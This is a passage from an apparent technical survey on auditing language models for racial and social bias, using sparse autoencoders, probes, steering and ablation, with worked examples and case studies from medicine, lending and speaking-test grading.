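*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes this result look less damaging. Features that appeared in only some runs had little individual effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and most responded to rare surface patterns in text. As a group, they tended to occupy the same regions of activation space in every run. For example, in two dimensions, one SAE might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). None of these features match, but both pairs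 span the same plane. An auditor should therefore treat a link as weak evidence unless it connects features that reappear across dictionaries.

### Absorption

SAEs can also miss associations. One cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases that the general feature's label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using spelling, because the first letter of a word is never in doubt. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

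The direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

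The sparsity penalty causes this. Let (1, 0) stand for the Republican Party and (0, 1) for whatever is specific to one Republican senator, so that the senator's name produces the activation (1, 1). Separate features for the party and the senator reconstruct this activation with strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single feature's lower total strength gives it a lower L1 penalty, so training favors leaving the party feature inactive when the senator's name appears.

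This can hide an association almost completely. Suppose again that a party feature is active in 100 of 1,000 documents, a crime feature in 50, and both in 20, for an NPMI of 0.35. If 15 of those 20 documents refer to the party only through the senator's name, absorption leaves the party feature active in 85 documents and both features in 5:

NPMI = ln[0.005 / (0.085 × 0.05)] / −ln 0.005 ≈ 0.03

The link to crime is now in the senator's feature, so an auditor who wants to measure a party's associations should include the features for its best-known members.

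Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity reduced absorption but did not remove it. Their test used the first letters of words, which is an artificial task, and absorption may be more or less common for social groups. But parties and religions have members, so they form the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption.

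### Rare and scattered ideas

Some ideas never get a feature. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had none for about 40% of London's boroughs. Nobody knows the full list of ideas in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. The most common direction was active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally look respectable. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

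TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so the task was possible. The other three recovered almost none even then. Artificial data leaves out the correlations between real ideas, so these percentages may not apply to language models. Common ideas are probably still easier to recover there, because the reconstruction error depends mostly on what appears often. A bias audit is therefore more likely to miss small groups than large ones.

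A model can also encode an attribute as small differences across many features. Suppose a person's race shifts each of 100 features by 0.2 standard deviations, and the features are otherwise independent and normally distributed. Each feature alone separates two groups with an AUC of about 0.56, which is easy to overlook. A probe that adds up all 100 has an AUC of about 0.92. Searching for a single race feature would fail here, as it did in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, but the model would still encode race clearly.

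### Comparison with probes and group means

Probes and differences between group means don't depend on how an SAE divides up the activations, so if they detect concepts better than SAE features do, this suggests that the division loses information. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods at two layers in each of two Gemma models, using 500 concepts per layer. The supervised methods had 144 labeled examples for each concept. Some test cases were difficult because a related word appeared with a different meaning. The difference in means was among the best detectors, and SAEs were not competitive.

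Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, which could hurt SAEs as well as help them. If a feature that detects the letters "coff" is labeled "coffee", the benchmark will count its response to "coffin" as an error, even though the feature detected its pattern correctly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, provide some evidence that labels and selection were part of the problem. When they chose and labeled features with supervision, SAEs came close to a common fine-tuning method on the same benchmark. That result concerns steering, though, and it relies on the kind of labeled data that SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

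*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the evaluation with 113 tasks, trained classifiers directly on SAE features, so its results are harder to blame on bad feature labels. The tasks included deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player and whether a tweet was happy. Peng and colleagues explain the result by noting that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This is a good explanation when training data is plentiful. SAE features also had no advantage when data was scarce, even though a few meaningful features could then be easier to learn from than thousands of mixed entries. They had no advantage with unbalanced classes or incorrect training labels either.

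### The speaking-test graders

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) found that an SAE can make a group easier to detect while making bias toward it harder to measure. Their paper, *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, studies automatic graders for English speaking tests. They trained probes for attributes such as gender and first language on the graders' activations, then measured 1 minus the cosine between each probe's direction and the gradient of the score, the direction that raises the score fastest. A value of 1 means the score is insensitive to the attribute, and a lower value means more of the attribute raises the score.

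In the last hidden layer of a grader that read transcripts, the cosine distance for Dutch speakers was 0.52. When Labroo and colleagues trained the probe on SAE features and converted its direction back to the original space, the distance rose to 0.92. This means the cosine similarity fell from 0.48 to 0.08, so most of the apparent bias was gone. Yet the SAE made the attributes easier to separate overall, and some probes that had been useless now worked.

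These results are compatible because separating two groups requires only some difference between them, while the bias measure depends on the direction of that difference. Suppose the score depends only on the first entry of an activation, so its gradient is (1, 0), and Dutch speakers differ from others by (1, 2) on average. The cosine between this difference and the gradient is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Suppose also that an SAE has a feature with direction (1, 0), which is active for strong answers from any country, and a feature with direction (0, 1), which is active only for Dutch speakers. A probe can separate the groups perfectly using the second feature alone. The probe's direction is then (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0 with the gradient, even though the grader still gives Dutch speakers higher scores.

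Labroo and colleagues conclude that the SAE weakens the signal an audit needs, because it is trained for accurate reconstruction, not agreement with the score. But the first entry may stand for speaking ability, in which case the grader should reward it and 0 is the better estimate of the effect of being Dutch. Dutch speakers in the dataset scored 0.82 points higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 6, so the original 0.48 probably partly reflects ability.

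The SAE also seems to have lost some real signal about proficiency, which a grader should be sensitive to. In the same layer, the cosine for the lowest proficiency threshold fell from 0.54 to 0.33. It also fell for the middle threshold but rose for the highest. Labroo and colleagues report that the loss was worst in small layers, and this one had only 20 entries. Their main example of a large layer that kept its signal is less convincing, because the cosine for Dutch speakers there started at only 0.04. In that layer, the cosine for the lowest proficiency threshold fell from 0.17 to 0.05.

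### Discovery instead of measurement

Peng and colleagues respond to results like these by recommending SAEs for discovery rather than detection, and they add that discovery can tolerate unreliable features. In one study they describe, researchers used an SAE to find candidate explanations for why some news headlines attract more readers. Once a feature suggests a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly and test whether it predicts engagement. This test doesn't rely on the feature, so a wrong feature label or a chance correlation does little lasting harm.

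This argument fits the comparisons with simpler methods well. The speaking-test study began with named attributes, so a plain probe was the natural choice, and the SAE only added a step that could lose information. The argument also holds despite most false findings, because checking can catch them, though this takes extra work. An auditor who tested the "Morocco" feature on new sentences would soon notice that it also responds to "morsel".

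But a claim about a model has to be tested on the model, not just on labeled texts. Labeled headlines can confirm that a concept predicts engagement, because that is a claim about headlines. If an SAE suggests that a model links a religion with violence, labeled texts can only show that the two appear together in writing. To test the model, an auditor could train a probe for violence on its activations and apply the probe to matched texts that differ only in the religion they mention.

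The reply is weakest on missed associations, because absorption and gaps in coverage affect which associations auditors find in the first place. An auditor can test a false link and reject it, but has no reason to test for one that never appeared. Finding no suspicious features is therefore weak evidence that the model is unbiased, especially toward groups that its training text rarely mentions.

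## How can an auditor test whether an association drives behavior?

An auditor who finds a suspicious association still has to test whether it affects the model's behavior. The most direct way is to change the activations while the model runs, either by adding a direction (steering) or removing one (ablation), and see whether the model's decisions change. Attribution takes less compute because it estimates the result without running the altered model.

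### Steering, ablation and attribution

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The direction can be a difference between group means, a probe's weights or an SAE feature. If v has length 1, ablation is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

which leaves nothing along v. Attribution works for any direction as it does for an SAE feature, with the activation's position along v in place of the feature's strength:

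attribution = (h · v)(v · g)

As before, g is the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over another. The result estimates how much ablating v would reduce that preference.

The two applications that differ only in the name again have activations a = (10, 1) and b = (10, −1), and the direction v is (0, 1). If the model passes an application only when the two entries add up to more than 10, a passes and b fails. Steering b by adding 2v turns it into (10, 1), and it passes. Ablating v turns both activations into (10, 0), so the model treats the applicants alike. The gradient of the sum is (1, 1), so the attribution is 1 for a and −1 for b. If the model uses only the first entry instead, the gradient is (1, 0), the attribution is 0, and neither steering nor ablation has any effect. A probe would separate the two names perfectly in both cases.

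Successful steering shows that a direction can change an output, and successful ablation shows that the output depended on something along that direction. Neither result alone shows that the model uses the direction at normal strength on normal inputs, because both methods can push activations to values they never naturally have. For example, if the activations along v are 11 and 9, setting them to 0 is a drastic change, and setting both to their average of 10 is safer. Attribution only predicts an effect, and the prediction fails when the output doesn't respond linearly.

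### An early removal test

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT's representations to find out which kinds the model relies on when it predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

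When Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT, its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before and 94.2% after), although a probe could detect phrase beginnings with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property affected word prediction. BERT may have used the phrase information in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the altered layer.

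Their method often removed too much. To erase the grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, accuracy fell to 8.7% after removing the directions the method chose and to 4.7% after removing random ones.

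They then tried a gentler method that removes one direction per label, calculated from group means. It needed only 41 directions for the same property. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT does seem to use this information, but the cleaner estimate of its importance is about 15 percentage points, compared with a drop of 87 in the original experiment. A third method, LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could find, gave a drop of about 7 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model after removal, a check introduced by Elazar and colleagues. Accuracy recovered almost completely with both newer methods, which suggests that these methods had removed little else.

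### Pushes that are too large

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change what it writes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the strength of a push as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer, which makes strengths comparable between layers and models. For a bias audit, the average difference between the two groups along v is an even more useful unit. If changing the name moves an activation by 3 units, adding 3 units imitates a change of name, but adding 60 moves the activation much further than a name could.

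Comparing the result with that of a random direction of the same length helps separate a specific effect from general disruption. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushing a small Qwen model from English toward Chinese made 99.4% of the characters in its output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of equal length. A random direction can also shift the measure being steered. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one lowered that measure by 6.6 percentage points at a high strength and by 7.8 points at twice that strength. The chosen direction had much larger effects, but one random direction isn't enough to show what a typical one does.

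A random direction may also be too weak a placebo, because changes along many directions can leave a model's output unaffected. Raj adds two stricter placebos. One is calculated in the usual way, but after shuffling the labels of the examples. The other is a direction scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real one does. In tests on four models and seven behaviors, such as flattery and refusal, the real directions clearly outperformed all three kinds of placebo.

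Raj also chose each layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on new questions. The effects on behavior held up well, with a correlation of 0.945 between the two sets, but side effects were more of a problem. When Raj allowed a loss of at most 1 percentage point on three general ability tests, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed on both behavior and ability. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% passed.

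The 1-point figure probably makes steering look more harmful than it is. A setting passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval stayed above the limit. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the interval extends down to about −1 point. Even so, some settings that passed damaged abilities outside the three tests.

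### Effects that follow the answer letter

Steering can also change a multiple-choice score for a reason unrelated to the idea being tested. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They calculated directions from prompts in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters. If a direction toward "expected" represents the idea, it should favor whichever letter now means "expected".

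Most of the effect followed the original target letter rather than the intended meaning. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering raised the preference for the original letter by 3.00 on a log-probability scale and lowered the preference for the intended meaning by 0.33. The effect on the letter was larger in all five rearrangements. On a different dataset of moral judgments, the effect on the meaning was larger, so the problem depends on the task. Since stereotype tests such as BBQ are multiple-choice, an auditor should shuffle the answer letters both when calculating a direction and when testing it.

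### Information that survives removal

Ablation can fail to change behavior even when the model uses the information, because another copy may remain or later layers may restore it from earlier tokens. In the Qwen experiment, ablating the language direction in early or middle layers had little effect on a model writing Chinese, but ablating it at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from about 89% to 17.6%. An auditor who tried only an early layer would have concluded that the direction didn't matter.

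*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablates a direction at all 80 layers of a model so that later layers can't restore what was removed. As a control, it also ablates a random direction. This changed the wording of 42 out of 50 answers in one test and 44 out of 50 in another, but the behavior under study remained. The control is a fair comparison because the random ablation did change the model's output.

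Some parts of a model also become active only when another part stops working, which can hide the importance of whatever the auditor removed. An ablation that doesn't change the model's behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a piece of information, unless the auditor also checks that the information is gone.

An auditor can also make the opposite error and find an effect that exists only in the data used to calculate the direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, removing 3 directions out of 4,096 cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%. Removing random directions had no effect, which suggested that those 3 directions mattered specifically. But when the researchers calculated the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Steering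 with these directions didn't reliably change the model's answers either.

### Interventions that wake an inactive pathway

An intervention can even produce exactly the expected behavior by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patching, a form of steering that takes its strength from another input. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, a researcher calculates

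patched activation = h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v)v

so that B's activation gets A's value along v and otherwise stays the same.

Their toy network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first entry, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, for a total of x. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends on x only through the third.

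Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two entries.

1. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Along the mixed direction they lie at 3.54 and 0.71, a difference of 2.83 that comes entirely from the first entry.
2. Adding 2.83 times the direction to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The patch has turned variation in the first entry into a change in the second.
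3. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly what we would expect if the direction carried the signal.

The third entry never changed. The patch worked by using a disconnected entry to activate a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this could easily happen in real models. In GPT-2 Small, one kind of layer computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. They gave the model sentences to complete. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so the right last word is "Mary". They then trained a direction in one of these layers to make the model choose the wrong name. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. Patching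 the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference, so the layer probably did not normally carry the signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that a correct direction can lie partly in dimensions that don't affect the output. In the toy network, the part of the correct direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test too.

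This counterexample works only if the remaining part is left shorter than length 1. If we scale it to length 1, patching along it gives 5, the same result as patching along the mixed direction. A network with only one output is too simple for the test to distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy network's division into disconnected, dormant and genuine directions is artificial, because rotating its middle layer would swap their roles.

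The reply's criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything relevant. A score like the reported 46.7% is possible without any change in behavior, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50%. The original paper had already defended this measure, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one decision, so a part that shifts the preference by half still matters. Both groups found a much better direction in the main activations passed from layer to layer, where patching changed about 70% to 75% of answers. It is therefore safer for an auditor to intervene on those activations and measure how often the model's answer changes.

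Even adding an ordinary difference in means can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two classes. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A unit in the next layer adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs zero for all four activations. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The network then assigns the input to class A only because of this unit, even though the unit outputs zero for every real member of class A.

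The push in this example exactly matches the usual difference between the classes, so a push of realistic size doesn't guarantee a realistic activation. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention moved real models' activations outside their usual range. They add that this is often harmless, because the unusual part may not affect later layers.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

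These problems make it hard to interpret an early test of social and political features. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features from the dictionary of 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed close to normal for all 29 features, but outside that range it fell sharply. The model still works between −5 and 5, but the features may never be that active in normal use.

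Several features had the effects their labels suggest when steered between −5 and 5. Raising an anti-abortion feature across that range increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising a left-wing feature reduced it by 47. But a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score on BBQ by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9.

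The link between abortion and immigration is probably at least partly real, because it also appears without steering. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave the model written instructions instead. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when they told it to generally support abortion rights and 51.5% of the time when they told it to generally oppose abortion. The model seems to treat the two positions as parts of one political outlook, as many people do.

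Other results suggest that some of the shift could come from the model becoming less decisive. A model guessing between two options would choose the anti-immigration answer about half the time, so more guessing could move a low share toward 50%. Instructions to strongly support abortion rights produced 40.9% anti-immigration answers, which doesn't fit a simple left–right link. A feature for political neutrality raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points, more than the anti-abortion feature did. Steering with many random directions of the same size would show how much of the 21.6 points comes from this drift.

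The evidence for a link between gender and age is weaker. The gender feature is active in discussions of bias, so increasing it may bring out all kinds of stereotypes or make the model less likely to answer "not enough info". The age score also seems easy to change, since a feature for balanced viewpoints lowered it by 17%. These results are not enough to conclude that the model links women with old age.

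### Features that change the output

Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict what steering it will do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this into a way to choose features. They steer feature i by changing its activation to

new activation = aᵢ + s × a_max

where s is the strength and a_max is the largest activation of any feature on the prompt. To score a feature, they strengthen it while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measure whether the words that its direction favors become more likely.

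In two Gemma models, few features both detected certain words and made those words more likely. Features in early layers mostly detected words in the input, while those that changed the output were mostly in later layers. For example, strengthening an early feature that detects the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Strengthening a later feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

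Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done badly. Much of that gain comes from comparing their results with the benchmark's published ones. At one layer, the published score was 0.191 and theirs was 0.546, but they already scored 0.293 without dropping any features. At the other layer, dropping features raised their score from 0.387 to 0.470. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, which is the fairer test, choosing features by output improved scores about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Asking the model to mention the concept scored above 1.07 at both layers.

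*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering stops improving, or gets worse, as researchers add more of the features with the highest statistical scores. Some of these features have little effect or the opposite effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested plain directions on 50 behaviors and found that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked.

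In a bias audit, selecting features by an output score based on their own words could exclude features that affect the model's decisions. For example, a feature that detects women's names may influence a hiring decision many layers later without making any woman's name more likely. An auditor would do better to score each feature by its effect on the decision under study, using attribution to narrow down the candidates and ablation to check them.

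### A minimum protocol

An auditor can guard against most of these errors with seven steps.

1. Measure the gap in decisions on matched pairs before changing any activations. Without a gap, there is no difference in behavior for the association to explain.
2. Calculate the direction from other texts, with different names, and shuffle any answer letters.
3. Steer by the natural difference between the groups, then by smaller and larger amounts. Plot decisions against strength, and check that the effect already appears at natural size.
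4. Repeat the test with at least 20 random directions and some placebos from shuffled labels. If the real direction were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of all 21 only about 5% of the time.
5. Ablate the direction at every layer from which the model could restore it, then train a new probe to see whether the information is gone.
6. Check what else changed. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, recommend testing general abilities, closely related behavior, and whether that related behavior survives unusual prompts. In a lending audit, the related behavior would include a proper response to income and debt.
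7. Fix every choice and repeat the test on new pairs.

Goyal and Daumé show why general ability tests are not enough. They found that steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests usually left general abilities and the refusal of plainly harmful requests intact, but made the models easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

### When steering succeeds and ablation fails

Suppose a model screens rental applications, and an auditor submits 1,000 matched pairs, each with one name typical of group A and one typical of group B. The model approves only the group A version in 110 pairs and only the group B version in 30. It treats both versions alike in the other 860. The gap in approval rates is (110 − 30)/1,000, or 8 percentage points. If names made no difference, we would expect the 140 unequal pairs to split about 70 to 70, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

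The auditor finds a direction along which the groups differ by 3 units on average. Typical activations have a length of 60, so the natural difference is 5% of that. The first tests give these approval rates:

| Intervention | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Move group B by 3 units toward group A | 70% | 69% | 1 point |
| Move group B by 3 units in a random direction (average of 20) | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
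| Set both groups to their average along the direction | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

Moving group B by 30 units instead cuts its approvals to 38%, and moving it the same distance in random directions cuts them to 40%. The auditor ignores these results because the model has stopped working properly.

At this stage, the auditor can conclude that a push of natural size along this direction can raise approvals, and that the effect is specific to this direction. The results don't show that the direction causes the gap, because the gap remains when the direction is removed. They also don't show that the model ignores group membership.

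A duplicate encoding of the group would explain all four rows. Suppose two entries of the activation both encode the group, with (1, 1) for A and (0, 0) for B, and the model gives an applicant a bonus if either entry reaches 1. Adding 1 to the first entry for group B gives (1, 0), which earns the bonus. Setting the first entry to 0.5 for everyone gives (0.5, 1) for A and (0.5, 0) for B, so A keeps the bonus and B still gets none. Attribution is zero for both entries because a small change in either one never affects who gets the bonus.

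To test this explanation, the auditor trains a new probe on the ablated activations. The new probe separates the groups with an AUC of 0.97, so the activations still contain information about group. The auditor then also sets both groups to their average along the new probe's direction. The model now approves 63% of group A and 62% of group B, while removing random pairs of directions leaves the gap at 8 points. The model responds to income and rent history as it did before, and the result holds on 1,000 new pairs.

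The auditor can now say that the two directions together carry information from the names that accounts for most of the gap in these applications. The auditor would need further tests to identify that information, because a name can suggest class or age as well as race. If the new probe had found nothing and the gap had remained, the more likely explanations would have been that steering had activated an otherwise inactive pathway, or that the model was getting the group from another token or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

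## What have these methods found about race in medical, lending and hiring decisions?

Researchers have applied parts of this protocol to models that assess patients, mortgage applicants and job candidates. There is good evidence that these models encode race. The evidence on whether they use it is much less consistent, and some of it depends on very strong interventions.

### A feature for Black patients

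Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied two Gemma-2 chat models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They ran hospital discharge summaries through published dictionaries of about 16,000 features, recorded each feature's highest activation in each summary, and trained a probe on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race, so explicit mentions could rarely account for the probe's predictions.

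In both models, the feature with the largest weight was one for African American identity. On its own, it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. It was active on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace hadn't listed any of these in advance. They found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one dictionary.

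The search favored features of this kind. If cocaine use appears more often in Black patients' records at this hospital, a feature that responds to both "Black" and cocaine use will predict race better than one that responds only to "Black". That could explain why this feature came first, but not why a single feature responds to both.

Many of the existing feature labels didn't fit medical text. Neuronpedia labels one feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the summaries it was active on heart valve replacements. Another, whose label refers to highway development, was active on words such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore wrote new labels from the clinical texts, which seems wise for an audit in any specialized field.

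### Steering toward belligerence

To test whether the feature affects answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They strengthened the feature using Arad and colleagues' method, and did the same with a feature for White people.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "yes" answers, Black feature | +51 points | +80 points |
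| Change in "yes" answers, White feature | −1 point | +9 points |
| Answers naming the patient as Black, Black feature | 100% | 78% |
| Answers naming the patient as White, White feature | 80% | 100% |

These effects are very large, and the contrast between the features suggests that disruption alone doesn't cause them. But the two features are not exact counterparts, because Ahsan and Wallace steered with White features from later layers. In the middle layers, they found only features that responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

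The researchers also chose the strength in a way that favored a large effect. They tried a range of strengths on 100 other summaries and divided the share of "yes" answers by the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model. This score is highest when the strength produces many "yes" answers without garbling the text. The resulting 51 and 80 points are therefore closer to the feature's maximum effect than to its effect in normal use.

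The feature responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration as well as to Black identity, so strengthening it should not be treated as changing race alone. It may also suggest a history of violence directly. A cleaner test would use a direction calculated from pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's stated race.

### The race that the model writes first

The prompt required the model to begin its answer with the patient's race. In one example, the 2B model without steering wrote that the note didn't mention race and answered "no". With steering, it wrote "African American" and answered "yes". A language model's earlier words affect what it writes next, so the feature could have changed the answer directly or by making the model write a race that then affected the answer.

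The race that the 9B model wrote in its answers could explain nearly all of the changes, but not every one. At least 80% of the answers must have switched from "no" to "yes", and only 78% named the patient as Black. Researchers could test this explanation by writing "African American" at the start of the answer without steering, or by steering without asking for the patient's race. If the written words alone raised "yes" answers by 51 points, a matched-pair test could have found the association without access to the model's activations.

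In an earlier study, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct whether 1,000 patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. They took activations from the sentences "The patient is Black" and "The patient is White" and inserted them at the end of the prompt. The model predicted depression 8.25 percentage points more often with the Black activations than with the White ones. When they stated the patient's race in the prompt instead, the difference was 4.3 points. This suggests that written race could account for about half of the effect, but the 8.25 figure has a margin of 5.8 points either way, so the two effects may be the same size. Some of the prompts also made the model state the patient's race or gender first.

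Stating race had only modest effects in the Gemma-2 models too. In Ahsan and Wallace's later tests, changing a patient's stated race from White to African American shifted the model's log-odds of answering "yes" by at most 0.51, which can change a probability by no more than about 13 percentage points. Those tests asked about diagnoses and pain medication, however, and race may matter more when it is written just before the answer than in the middle of a note. Stating race probably contributed to the rise in predicted belligerence but seems unlikely to account for all of it.

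None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. This is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than it sounds, because the prompt put the explanation after the "yes" or "no". The explanation therefore can't have influenced the answer and may just be a plausible justification.

### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next removed the Black feature while the models wrote vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional patients with a given condition. They compared this with instructing the models to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table shows the share of 500 vignettes that described a Black patient.

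| Condition | No change | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction in all three cases. Part of the drop may come from replacing the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Running the model on the reconstruction with the feature left in place would show whether it does.

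The results differed for decisions about more detailed cases. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether patients were at risk of the same three conditions and whether patients in pain should receive medication. They made two versions of each case, one with a Black patient and one with a White one. All five combinations of task and model showed a statistically significant difference by race, but the direction varied. On pain medication, the 2B model favored Black patients and the 9B model favored White patients.

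Removing seven race-related features from the 2B model, or nine from the 9B model, changed the preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. But this percentage can understate an intervention's effect. Suppose the preference for "yes" is 10 for a Black patient and 9.5 for a White one. Removing the whole racial gap by lowering 10 to 9.5 would change the preference by only 5%.

The gap itself is more informative, and removing the features didn't change it in three of the five cases. Removing them reduced the gap by 0.05 out of 0.51 (about 10%) for fibroids and by 0.03 out of 0.18 (about 17%) for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Removing features from five layers at once didn't help noticeably. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four cases. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model favor "yes" for White patients.

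### Equal mortgage decisions and unequal activations

In lending, Tripathy and Buckmann found almost no difference between a model's decisions on mortgage applications with White and Black names. Gemma-3-12B approved only the White-name version in 12 of their 1,500 pairs of applications, and only the Black-name version in 10. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in approval rates (White minus Black) runs from about −0.5 to 0.75 percentage points, so a large bias is very unlikely in this setting. The strength of the model's preference for approval, a more sensitive measure than the decision, didn't differ significantly either.

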